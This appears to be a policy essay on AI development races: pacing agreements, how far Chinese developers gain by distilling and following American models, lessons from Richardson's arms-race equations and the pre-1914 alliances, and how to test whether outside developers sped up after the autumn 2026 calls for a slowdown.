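Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but each is tempted to be unsafe. At this speed, when every developer competes with every other, unsafe development tends to prevail if the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, although safe development would be better for the group. Placing the developers on a grid, where each competes only with its neighbours, barely changes this.

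Cimpeanu and colleagues found that unsafe development becomes much less common, across almost all the conditions they tested, when a few developers have many connections and most have few. The payoffs suggest why. An unsafe hub (a developer with many connections) earns 75 from each race at first, but only 37.5 once its neighbours copy it. A safe hub earns 50 from each race when its neighbours copy it, so its success lasts. They conclude that influencing a small minority of developers could move the whole population towards safety.

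This would mean that who joins a pacing agreement matters more than how many join. If small developers take their methods and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, restraint by those three could spread to the small developers without further agreement. It probably wouldn't spread as easily to Chinese developers, which have different investors and answer to a different government. The real industry has only a handful of leading developers, and each watches all the others, so it may resemble the fully connected case more than a network of a thousand.

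### How much outsiders gain by following

The models so far assume that an outsider can advance at full speed whatever the leader does. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis challenges this for Chinese developers, which it compares to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream.

Distillation is only one form of fast following. Chinese developers can also adopt methods that American developers have shown to work, read about promising techniques, hire from the same social circles or steal secrets. Following also saves money. Leading companies pay high prices for new training data and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell the same data and environments to others months later for much less.

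ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they didn't follow them. The estimate combines two sets of figures. The research group Epoch puts the current gap at about seven months on average. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past experience should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, based partly on experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

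The result depends heavily on the ratio of computing power. If a lead grows by the same number of months each time the ratio doubles, IFP's figures imply 3.25 months per doubling. Parrack estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much computing power as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At 9 to 1, the expected lead is about 10 months, about 3 more than the gap Epoch measured, and following could explain the difference. At 3.5 to 1, the expected lead is about 6 months, which is less than the measured gap and leaves nothing for following to explain. The two ratios measure different things, and nobody has established which is the right one to use.

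Epoch dates models by public release, which may understate the American lead because American companies often hold models back while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer. If so, and if the lead would be 13 months without following, then following shortens the lead by only 4 months.

ChinaTalk disputes the argument that Chinese developers keep up because they use their chips more efficiently. It argues that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find better methods sooner. It accepts that Chinese developers have made important discoveries, especially about efficiency, but says American developers have made far more and can also learn from the Chinese discoveries.

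American companies have also been making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. It expects distillers to find ways around these defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

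Distillation is hardest to stop in coding. A programmer who uses an American model has to see the code it writes and the actions it takes, even if the developer hides its reasoning. A distiller can then test which code works. In one group of distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, about 13 million of 16 million exchanges came from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which focused on coding. ChinaTalk considers coding the area where Chinese developers have most followed American ones and come closest to them. It may also be the most dangerous area, since models that program well can help build their successors or attack computers.

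### Restricted inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways in which American developers might slow down, and their effects on Chinese developers differ.

In the first, companies restrict what goes into new models, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability requires several times as much computing power. The table applies the rule of 3.25 months per doubling and assumes that following still recovers half of the lead.

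| Share of American computing power still in use | Advantage over Chinese developers | Lead without following | Lead with following |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

These are rough figures for the long run. A cut wouldn't take full effect immediately, because models already in training would still be released. The rule also describes how progress depended on computing power in the past, when people did most of the research. If the insiders stopped using AI to automate research and an outsider didn't, the outsider could gain much faster than the table shows.

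In the second scenario, companies keep building at the same speed but hold finished models longer for safety tests. This is close to what Musk described. ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing, since capabilities inside the companies keep growing. It could still slow Chinese developers down, because the models they learn from would be older.

Suppose American companies now release a model two months after finishing it, and Chinese developers match it seven months after the release. The American companies then hold each model for another six months. The table shows the results if Chinese developers depend on the releases not at all, partly, or completely.

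| | Gap from completion of the American model | Gap from its release |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9 months | 7 months |
| Chinese progress unaffected | 9 months | 1 month |
| Chinese models arrive 3 months later | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chinese models arrive 6 months later | 15 months | 7 months |

In the second row, Chinese models would look almost level with American ones to customers, even though the American companies were as far ahead as before. Critics could take this as proof that the slowdown had given away the lead. Some customers might also switch to Chinese models, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue lost by American companies would go to Chinese ones.

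Neither scenario shows how hard Chinese developers would race. A developer that had to replace copying with its own research could progress more slowly while racing harder. That outcome could suit insiders who only want to stay ahead, but not those who hope the whole industry will be more careful.

### How large a lead is enough

The result of applying Amodei's rule depends on how much outsiders rely on the leaders. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and cut their speed by half. If Chinese developers keep their full speed, they catch up in 14 months. If half of their progress comes from following the Americans, and that half slows in proportion, they move at three quarters of their old speed and catch up in 28 months. If all of their progress comes from following, they also slow to half speed and never catch up.

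Parrack argues that the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China even without a lead in research. A leading American laboratory's 3.5 to 1 advantage in research computing might make its research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's when their models are equally capable. By this estimate, the American laboratory could cut its research computing to about 29 per cent of its current level and still match the Chinese laboratory's speed. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace could reduce overall speed only a little, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

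Parrack acknowledges that this argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips and the United States couldn't. By his ratio, three or four Chinese laboratories together would have about as much computing power as the leading American one. The argument would also be weaker if export controls failed.

Opponents of a slowdown, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expect it to help Chinese developers, and there is a reasonable case for that view. A company that copies the leaders may be able to do original research but prefer copying because it costs less. If the leaders produced less to copy, it could move money and staff to its own ideas. Its speed while following would then be a poor guide to its speed without a leader. It would need only one important discovery during the pause to pass companies that had agreed to pause their research.

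Qian doubts that China's other supposed advantages would make this likely:

- **Researchers:** Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks.
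- **Data:** Chinese and American developers train largely on the same internet, and Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of it.

These replies don't apply to an American company outside the agreement. Meta can buy the best chips, hire in the same cities and pay similar salaries. It may learn from the leaders' releases, but it doesn't face the shortages that make following the leaders so valuable to Chinese developers. The outsider best placed to get ahead during a slowdown could therefore be a Californian company such as Meta, which may explain why Amodei wants a law that covers companies unwilling to join.

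It is also unclear what kind of lead would count. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long. A company could be a year ahead in mathematics but only three months ahead in coding, so a slowdown that is safe by the first measure could be too long by the second.

Qian thinks no lead will ever seem large enough. People she met in Washington wanted tighter export controls so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing down, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible. Unless the required lead is fixed in advance, his rule could become a reason to race now and slow down later, and outsiders would see developers racing without seeing any slowdown.

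### What would decide between the two views

The dispute is partly about facts that somebody could measure. The table sets out what each view predicts.

| Measurement | If outsiders depend on following | If outsiders can pass on their own |
|---|---|---|
| The gap after distillation becomes harder | Widens, especially in the skills they copied most | Stays about the same |
| The gap after leaders delay their releases | Later models from outsiders as well | Outsiders keep to their old schedule |
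| New methods and abilities | Outsiders usually have them after the leaders release or publish them | Outsiders often have them first |
| Results for the same computing power | Worse when they can't use the leaders' models or data | About as good without them |

Anthropic's new defences against distillation are already a partial test of how much Chinese developers gain by following the leaders. If following is worth about six months and the defences work as well as the company says, Chinese progress should slow noticeably. The clearest comparison would be between mathematics, where hiding a model's reasoning protects most of what a distiller wants, and coding, where much of it stays visible. If the gap between Chinese and leading models widened in mathematics but not in coding, that would be good evidence that following matters. If it widened in neither, either the defences failed or Chinese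 developers need the leaders less than ChinaTalk believes.

Two other measurements would make these tests easier to interpret. One is each laboratory's computing power, counted the same way in both countries, because the estimates of 3.5, 9 and 16 to 1 lead to such different conclusions. The other is the date each American model reached a given capability inside the company, which embedded evaluators could record. Without that date, a longer delay before release would look like a loss of the American lead.

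None of this would show whether an outsider wants to overtake the insiders. If it catches up with them and then delays its next large training run, it is behaving as it would in the pacing equilibrium. If it instead starts the largest run it can afford, the insiders have slowed down too much.

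## Alliances in arms races

Governments have dealt with being left out of alliances for much longer than AI developers have. A country whose neighbours form a military alliance has to judge how much of their combined strength it might face and what they want the alliance for.

### Counting two rivals instead of one

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began trying to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equation for one country as

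dx/dt = ky − ax + g.

Here x is the country's own arms and y is its rival's. The country arms faster the more its rival has (k) and more slowly the more it already has, because arms are a burden (a). It also arms to some extent without any threat, because of grievances or ambitions (g). When it stops adding arms, its steady level is

x = (k/a)y + g/a.

Since k is positive, effort is always a strategic complement in this equation. Richardson assumed this, so the equation can't show whether it is true.

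Suppose k/a is 0.5 and g/a is 10. A country with one rival whose arms level is 40 settles at 30. If that rival allies with a neighbour that also has 40, and the country now counts both as hostile, it settles at 50. If the allies use the alliance to save money and each cut to 30, the country settles at 40. The allies would have to cut to 20 each to bring the country back to 30.

A country that already counted both neighbours as enemies would start at 50, and the same alliance with the same savings would bring it down to 40. An AI developer that already competes with both members of an alliance is in a similar position. A developer that used to buy its models from a member, and now fears losing access to them, has instead gained a rival.

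The allies also respond to the outsider. Richardson assumed that allies stop arming against each other ("the defense coefficients between allies sink to zero"). In *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, Šiljak (1976) proved that in a stable race such an alliance is likely to lower the steady level of arms in every country, including those outside it. In the table, each of three countries keeps 10 units of arms plus a quarter of the arms it counts as hostile.

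| Situation | Each ally's arms | Outsider's arms |
|---|---|---|
| All three arm against one another | 20 | 20 |
| Two ally, and the outsider reacts as before | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Two ally, and the outsider reacts a third more strongly | 15 | 20 |
| Two ally, and the outsider reacts twice as strongly | 16.7 | 26.7 |

An alliance can stop a runaway arms race. If each country added 0.6 units of arms for every unit its enemies held, instead of 0.25, any two enemies alone would settle at 25 units each, but three mutual enemies would arm without limit. If two of the three allied, the allies would settle at about 57 units each and the outsider at about 79.

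Šiljak acknowledges that outsiders may react more strongly to countries that have allied, but the proof of this reassuring result leaves that possibility out. In the example, a reaction one third stronger is enough to cancel the whole benefit, as the last two rows of the table show.

### When allies save on arms

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explain why members of an alliance may arm less. If one member's forces also protect the others, each member has a reason to leave the cost to its partners. They conclude that alliances spend too little on defence and that large members pay more than their share.

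For example, without an alliance, a large country might keep 50 units of arms and a small one 30. If the large country's arms protect both equally once they ally, the small one can disarm, and their combined arms fall from 80 to 50. An outsider that had counted both as hostile would then cut its own arms from 50 to 35, by the first formula above.

Real allies don't go that far. The lecture slides *International Alliances* put defence spending in NATO in 1964 at 9 per cent of national product in the United States, 7 per cent in Britain, 3.7 per cent in Belgium and 3.3 per cent in Denmark. Turkey, one of the smaller economies, spent 5.8 per cent, more than West Germany. It bordered the Soviet Union and couldn't leave the defence of its frontier to others.

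How much an ally free-rides depends on how much it benefits from its partner's spending. An AI developer's data centre mainly serves its own customers, so its partner still needs its own. Shared research is closer to shared defence, because both partners benefit from what either spends on it.

Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, treats arms and alliances as two ways for a country to become more secure, with different political drawbacks. Arms take money from other uses, while an alliance requires a country to give up aims that conflict with its partner's. Standard theories imply that Austria and France should have allied against Prussia in the 1860s. Morrow argues that they armed separately because this was politically easier than forming an alliance.

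A firm outside an alliance can also respond by finding partners of its own, as governments did when they set up rival semiconductor consortia, and its spending might then hardly change. But having partners doesn't always keep spending down. Morrow cites figures showing that French military spending rose from 8.2 per cent of national income in 1938 to 22.8 per cent in 1939, although France had Britain on its side. Part of that rise came after war had begun.

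### What a defensive alliance looks like from outside

Members usually say that their alliance is defensive, but an outsider can't be sure that it will stay that way. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes the problem this creates for the members. A country that gives its ally weak support risks abandonment, because the ally may leave or fail to help in a crisis, but strong support risks entrapment in a war over the ally's interests.

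Supporting an ally firmly may deter an aggressive opponent. But if the opponent only wants security, firm support may frighten it into arming, which makes the allies draw closer still. Snyder calls this an insecurity spiral. Conciliating the opponent could stop the spiral, but it could also alienate the ally or convince an aggressive opponent that it can demand more.

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary from 1905 to 1916, faced this choice. By Snyder's account, he understood that Germany feared encirclement and that the increasingly close ties between Britain, France and Russia were provoking that fear. He could do little, because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to reassure Germany.

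Snyder thinks the dilemma is worse when there are several great powers, because allies have other partners to turn to. The AI industry also has several leading developers. An alliance member that tried to reassure an outsider, perhaps by offering it early access to shared research, might drive away a partner that had joined to gain an advantage.

### Germany and the Entente, 1904–14

The blocs that fought in 1914 took decades to form. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a secret defensive treaty against Russia on 7 October 1879, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. France and Russia completed an alliance in 1894. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in April 1904, in the Entente Cordiale, and with Russia in August 1907, but neither settlement promised military help.

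In 1905 Germany, which was outside the Entente between Britain and France, tried to split the two by challenging France over Morocco. The attempt brought them closer together. Britain backed France, and the British and French military staffs began secret talks.

The naval race was already under way. German laws of 1898 and 1900 had committed the country to a long expansion of its fleet, according to *The Security Dilemma and the Causes of World War I*, a student essay published in Fresh Writing. The second law raised the planned number of battleships from 19 to 38. In 1906, Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every existing battleship, including Britain's own. The table shows how many ships of the new type each country included in its annual programme, excluding those paid for by British colonies and dominions.

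| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 |

Britain ordered only two ships in 1908, partly to save money and partly in the hope of slowing the naval race, but Germany ordered four. The Admiralty then feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule, and Britain ordered eight in 1909. That fear proved exaggerated, but British ministers had to act on the information they had.

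Germany didn't change its shipbuilding rate in response to either British decision. A 1908 law had fixed the rate at four ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that, and a 1912 law added three ships to the later years.

Britain's rule for the size of its navy was close to one of Richardson's equations. As Smith notes, Britain had aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. In March 1912, Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, announced that it would instead aim for a 60 per cent lead over Germany in the new battleships. Friendship with France had left Britain with fewer possible enemies, but Churchill said it would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing plans.

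In 1912, Britain and France divided their naval duties by region. Britain moved battleships from the Mediterranean towards home, and France moved its Atlantic battleships to the Mediterranean. Each could then put more ships where it needed them most without building any, an efficiency gain much like that of a merger. In letters exchanged that November, the two governments stated that neither had promised to fight, but France had left its northern coast exposed in the expectation of British help.

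By then Germany was turning to its army. It added about 29,000 men under a 1912 law and about 136,000 under another in 1913. Its naval spending fell from over half of its army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913. France replied in 1913 by lengthening military service from two years to three, and Russia approved a large expansion of its army in 1914.

### How much did the Entente cause?

The original German fleet plan was at least four years older than the Entente, so the Entente can't explain it. But the Entente may have made the fleet less useful. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, had expected that Britain wouldn't dare fight Germany, because even a victory would leave the British navy too weak to face France and Russia. That threat became much less serious once Britain had settled its disputes with both countries. Germany could have responded by building less. Instead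 it raised its building rate in 1908, though Dreadnought had also given it a reason to build, because it could start almost level in a new class of ship.

Richardson tested his equation by comparing the budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary, leaving out Britain. These budgets help separate the influences.

| Defence spending, £ million | 1909 | 1911 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
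| France and Russia | 115.3 | 127.8 | 166.7 |
| Germany | 63.1 | 62.5 | 95.4 |
| Austria-Hungary | 20.8 | 24.6 | 26.9 |

The four countries' combined spending rose by £5.6 million in the first year and by £50.3 million in the last, and Richardson took this accelerating growth as support for his equation. But Germany's spending was flat from 1909 to 1911, after the Entente and the agreement with Russia were in place, and then rose by 53 per cent in two years.

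In those two years, Britain supported France in a second crisis over Morocco (1911), the Balkan wars weakened Austria-Hungary's position, and Russia was recovering from its 1905 defeat by Japan. The Franco-Russian alliance contributed to the threat, since French loans helped Russia build railways towards the German frontier, but the treaty was nearly twenty years old. Germany was probably reacting much more to its rivals' growing strength and to signs that they would act together than to the signing of any agreement.

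Britain and Russia began naval talks in 1914 that alarmed Germany even though they were confidential. Germany had learned of them from an informant in the Russian embassy in London. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, then avoided confirming the talks in public, which made his assurances harder to believe.

Some historians also doubt that fear of the Entente drove Germany. Snyder notes that some researchers have argued Germany wanted a war. If so, reassuring Germany might not have helped. An article in Military Strategy Magazine disputes that the arms race pushed the powers towards war and attributes the race to the strategies they had chosen.

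### What the statistics show

Most studies of alliances and arms races ask whether they lead to war, and few measure how much an outsider arms after its rivals form an alliance. In *The Steps to War* (2008), Paul Senese and John Vasquez examined which disputes involving the threat or use of force between states from 1816 to 2001 led to war within five years. War was more likely when the states disputed territory, had a history of rivalry or were in an arms race. Outside allies also raised the risk, though more clearly before 1945 than during the Cold War.

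Countries that expect a war look for allies and buy weapons, so that expectation could explain the alliances, the arms purchases and any war that follows. Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2011 that countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked, which suggests that some alliances deter attacks. In the same year, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl argued that arms races occur mainly between established rivals, so a study has to separate the effect of the race from that of the rivalry.

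Alliances also make it hard to count independent cases. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. He counted the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of countries. When Diehl combined such cases and changed the measure of an arms race, only 3 of 12 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 10 of 74 without one. Researchers studying AI could make the same mistake by treating ten developers' reactions to one alliance as ten independent tests.

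The evidence on hostile neighbours is closer to the outsider's problem. William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000, using an estimate of each country's yearly risk of a deadly military dispute. They found that each extra percentage point of risk raised military spending by about 3 per cent. If a new alliance raised an outsider's risk from 5 to 8 per cent, the outsider would therefore spend about 9 per cent more on its military. The study doesn't measure how much, if at all, alliances raise this risk.

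Direct tests of Richardson's equation are less encouraging. Smith describes limited evidence that rivals react to each other's spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan fitted the equation better than most rivals from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seemed to break down after that, around the time both openly became nuclear powers. Two countries' budgets can also grow together because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both fear a third country. *The Quest for Security* reports an "overwhelming lack of empirical support" for broader theories that explain arms and alliances by the balance of power.

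### Where firms differ from countries

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Firms have more to think about because they have choices that a threatened country doesn't.

Unlike a country in an arms race, an AI developer can leave the race by selling itself to an insider or by changing its business. For example, it can stop training its own models and license an insider's. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then turned to serving business customers. A stronger alliance could lead other outsiders to leave the race too, which would cut their racing effort almost to zero.

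Two rival AI developers can also both sell more when each improves its models. In an arms race, by contrast, two hostile countries that each build ten more warships both pay for them without becoming safer. Suppose the two developers share a market worth 100 equally, and better models enlarge it to 150. Each firm's revenue rises from 50 to 75, although their market shares are unchanged.

The same revenue eases the financial burden that slows an arms race in Richardson's equation, because a busy data centre can earn enough to help pay for the next one, whereas a battleship costs money every year. AI developers might therefore keep expanding long after two governments in an arms race would have run short of money, whether or not a hostile alliance existed.

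The comparison with countries works best for developers whose governments see AI as a source of military power. Such a government may give public money to a developer that falls behind, and may block its sale to a foreign competitor. The developer is also more likely to see foreign restraint as a hostile plan, as the Global Times did in September.

### Does racing provoke racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. They may conclude that they have to keep up to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. The argument concerns countries, mainly the United States and China, and an AI system powerful enough to let its owner dominate the others.

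They begin with the payoffs implied by the view they oppose, then change them in steps.

| Payoffs to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | The other races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

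They warn that only the order of the numbers matters. In the first two rows, a country does better by racing, whatever its opponent does. In the third, racing is never worse than holding back. The argument depends on the last row, and therefore on whether countries could make an agreement they could check and enforce.

With the numbers in the last row, a country should hold back if the chance that its opponent will hold back too is above one third. If that chance is 30 per cent, the country should race, because racing has an expected payoff of 1.6 and holding back has 1.5. But even a modest effect of its racing on the opponent can reverse this decision. If racing would cut the chance to 10 per cent, it would earn only 1.2, and the country should hold back.

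Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer little direct evidence that one country's decision to race would lead another to race. They argue that no full race was under way in 2025, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers gave their models away. That is a good reason to doubt that a race was inevitable, but it doesn't demonstrate this effect. They also take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless.

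According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who favour racing expect a rival such as China to race anyway and think restraint would only give it the lead. These advocates also argue that safety researchers need more capable systems to study, which a slower leader would produce later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, writes that the survival of the free world will be at stake.

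The naval race gives this side some support. When Britain cut its programme in 1908, Germany didn't cut its own. In February 1913, after Britain had outbuilt Germany for four years, Tirpitz publicly accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. Greater effort by the leader seems to have helped discourage the outsider, as in the lottery contest. But by then Germany was shifting spending to its army, and its neighbours were expanding their own armies in response.

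A country that can't catch up won't necessarily give up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect countries that fear defeat to consider stealing the leader's models, sabotaging its data centres or even attacking them with missiles. An observer who counted only the outsider's own computing power would wrongly conclude that it had stopped racing.

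## Measuring whether outsiders sped up

Ten leading Chinese AI companies released 16 new models in September 2026, the month American executives called for a slower pace, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. NDTV Profit cited the count as a sign that Chinese firms had little interest in slowing down. Even if the count is right, the call may not have caused any of the releases, because companies usually start preparing a model months before it comes out.

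### A procedure

A fair test has five steps, and the observer should finish the first three before looking at any results.

1. Fix the date on which outsiders learned of the deal. This may be earlier than the signing, since firms act on rumours.
2. List the outsiders. If newcomers join the list later, the total rises even if no firm works harder.
3. Choose the measures, and decide how large a change would count as a response.
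4. Estimate what the outsiders would have done without the deal.
5. Look for anything else that changed at about the same time.

Choosing the measures beforehand guards against mistaking chance for a real speed-up. If an observer checks six independent measures, each with a one-in-ten chance of jumping at random, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one will jump. The press will probably report that one.

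The delays in the table are rough judgements of how long a firm's decision takes to show up.

| Measure | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | One to three years | The same machines also serve customers |
| Funds raised | Two to six months | Depends on investors' mood as well as the firm's plans |
| Computing capacity | One to two years if built, weeks if rented | Firms can hide what they rent abroad |
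| Releases | Weeks for an update, six months or more for a flagship | A small update counts as much as a flagship |
| Capability indices | As for releases, plus time for testing | Mix a firm's own effort with what it copied |
| Safety work published | Several months | Firms can do the work without publishing it, or publish for show |

A firm's capital spending can rise long after it decides to speed up. Google declared its "code red" in December 2022, but Alphabet's capital spending didn't jump until 2024, so an observer who relied on capital spending would have missed the response for a year.

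Usage figures are easy to find but don't measure effort, because a firm can win customers by cutting its price without putting more into getting ahead. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese models received about 48 per cent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, in the week of 5 to 11 October. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3 per cent. But DeepSeek, one of the Chinese firms, charges as little as 15 cents for text that costs $2 to process with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

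### Comparing outsiders with somebody else

Difference-in-differences is the usual way to estimate what would have happened without a deal. It takes the change in outsiders' effort and subtracts the change among similar firms that the deal didn't affect. The result is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the deal, so it helps to check that they were changing at the same rate beforehand.

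In this invented example, every firm's racing effort starts at 100 and would have reached 130 without the deal.

| What the deal really did | Outsiders afterwards | Comparison firms afterwards | Estimated effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders add 20, comparison firms don't react | 150 | 130 | +20 |
| Both groups add 20 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Outsiders add 20, comparison firms cut 10 | 150 | 120 | +30 |
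| Outsiders don't react, comparison firms are insiders and cut 15 | 130 | 115 | +15 |

The estimate is correct only when the comparison firms don't react. In the last row, an observer comparing Chinese outsiders with American insiders would conclude that the outsiders had sped up, although their effort had not changed. SEMATECH's effect on its members was hard to measure for the same reason.

No group of leading AI developers is unaffected by a deal, so a comparison group would have to come from elsewhere. A company that makes weather-forecasting models might not react to a deal between chatbot developers, but there is no reason to expect its spending to grow at the same rate as theirs, even without the deal.

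A better substitute is often a plan that the outsider made before the deal. If a company told investors in June that it would spend $10 billion the next year and it spends $13 billion, the extra $3 billion needs explaining. This comparison excludes spending the company had already planned, but it doesn't show that the deal caused the increase. Private plans are harder to use, because reporters usually learn of them from unnamed people after a company has failed to meet them.

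### Whether the insiders slowed down

An observer has to check that a slowdown happened before asking how outsiders responded to it. As of 20 September, the industry had taken no collective action to slow development, according to 郑 (2026) in *AI周报*, a weekly review from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Two days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour after that. Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, notes that these releases came only ten days after Amodei's essay. Opus 5.5 cost customers 40 per cent less to run than its predecessor, and OpenAI halved its already discounted prices.

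September's model releases are weak evidence about decisions made that month, so they don't prove that the insiders were insincere. Anthropic postponed its next large training run, but that run wasn't due to start until November, and the delay could affect its releases only in 2027. OpenAI lost time to forced pauses and a cancelled release because of its own troubles, not because of an agreement with anyone. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of AI models.

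For most of the autumn, outsiders faced competitors that talked about slowing down but kept releasing models. Most of the formal models of outsiders' responses start from a real change in the insiders' effort, and outsiders could see hardly any. The talk might have changed what outsiders expected, but only if they believed the executives. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, didn't. "No company will actually slow down," he told Global Times. A developer that agreed with him had no reason to speed up or slow down in response.

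### Sixteen models in a month

Nikkei's count covers about ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. According to *不聽美企喊放慢？* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the count includes models that generate images or speech but leaves out products built on another company's model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, one of the best-known models, came out on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-FlashX came out on 18 September, six days after the essay. Six days is too short to develop a model from scratch, though a company might bring a launch forward.

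The 16 models in September can't be reliably compared with an earlier list. 凤凰网's *70天超10款模型* (2026) names ten Chinese models released from 1 June to 14 August, or about four a month, which would make September look like a fourfold increase. But the compilers say their list is incomplete. One of the ten was also a DeepSeek model with the same design and size as its predecessor and only its later training redone.

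The website BenchLM provides a more consistent series, which 聯合新聞網 also reports. It counts only large language models, from eight Chinese companies.

| 2026 | Large language models released |
|---|---|
| January to March | 2 |
| April to June | 17 |
| July to September | 20 |

The big rise in model releases came in the spring, before the call. Whether the third quarter was fast or slow depends on the baseline. The companies released 20 models that quarter, which is three more than if releases had stayed at the second-quarter level, but far fewer than the 32 expected if they had kept rising by 15 per quarter. Only the last 18 days of the third quarter came after the essay.

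A single month is also a small sample. The third quarter averaged between six and seven models a month. If releases came at random at that rate, about one month in seven would have ten or more.

Several other causes were already at work. In early August, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*, described five major Chinese models released in eight weeks. It credited competition inside China with speeding up schedules and quoted an analyst who said the country's developers were "trapped in a brutal price war". Companies from other parts of the technology industry were also starting to build their own models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. Many of the September models were small and cheap, and demand for such models had grown because AI agents process so much text.

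Alibaba's announcement of 22 September is more interesting than any of these releases because it was a commitment to future racing effort made after the call. Alibaba said it planned a Qwen model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), two to four times as many as its existing flagship. The company may well have decided on this earlier, but an observer could at least ask when it ordered the chips.

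### Money and objections

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, announced on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan, about $5 billion. Exame (2026) presented this as evidence that Chinese companies were accelerating. The announcement came one day after Amodei's essay, too soon for the essay to have prompted the deal. The planned use of the money is more informative than the timing, because most of it was for racing to build more capable AI. Zhipu said that 60 per cent, about $3 billion, would go to its next generation of models and to a system able to train itself.

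NDTV Profit relays Bloomberg's reports that Moonshot had closed a funding round that valued the company at about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. The essay probably didn't prompt either company to seek money, but investors could have put in more if they thought the American leaders were about to hold back. Testing that would require the terms each company was offering in August. Anthropic raised nearly seven times as much in its stock market listing as DeepSeek was seeking.

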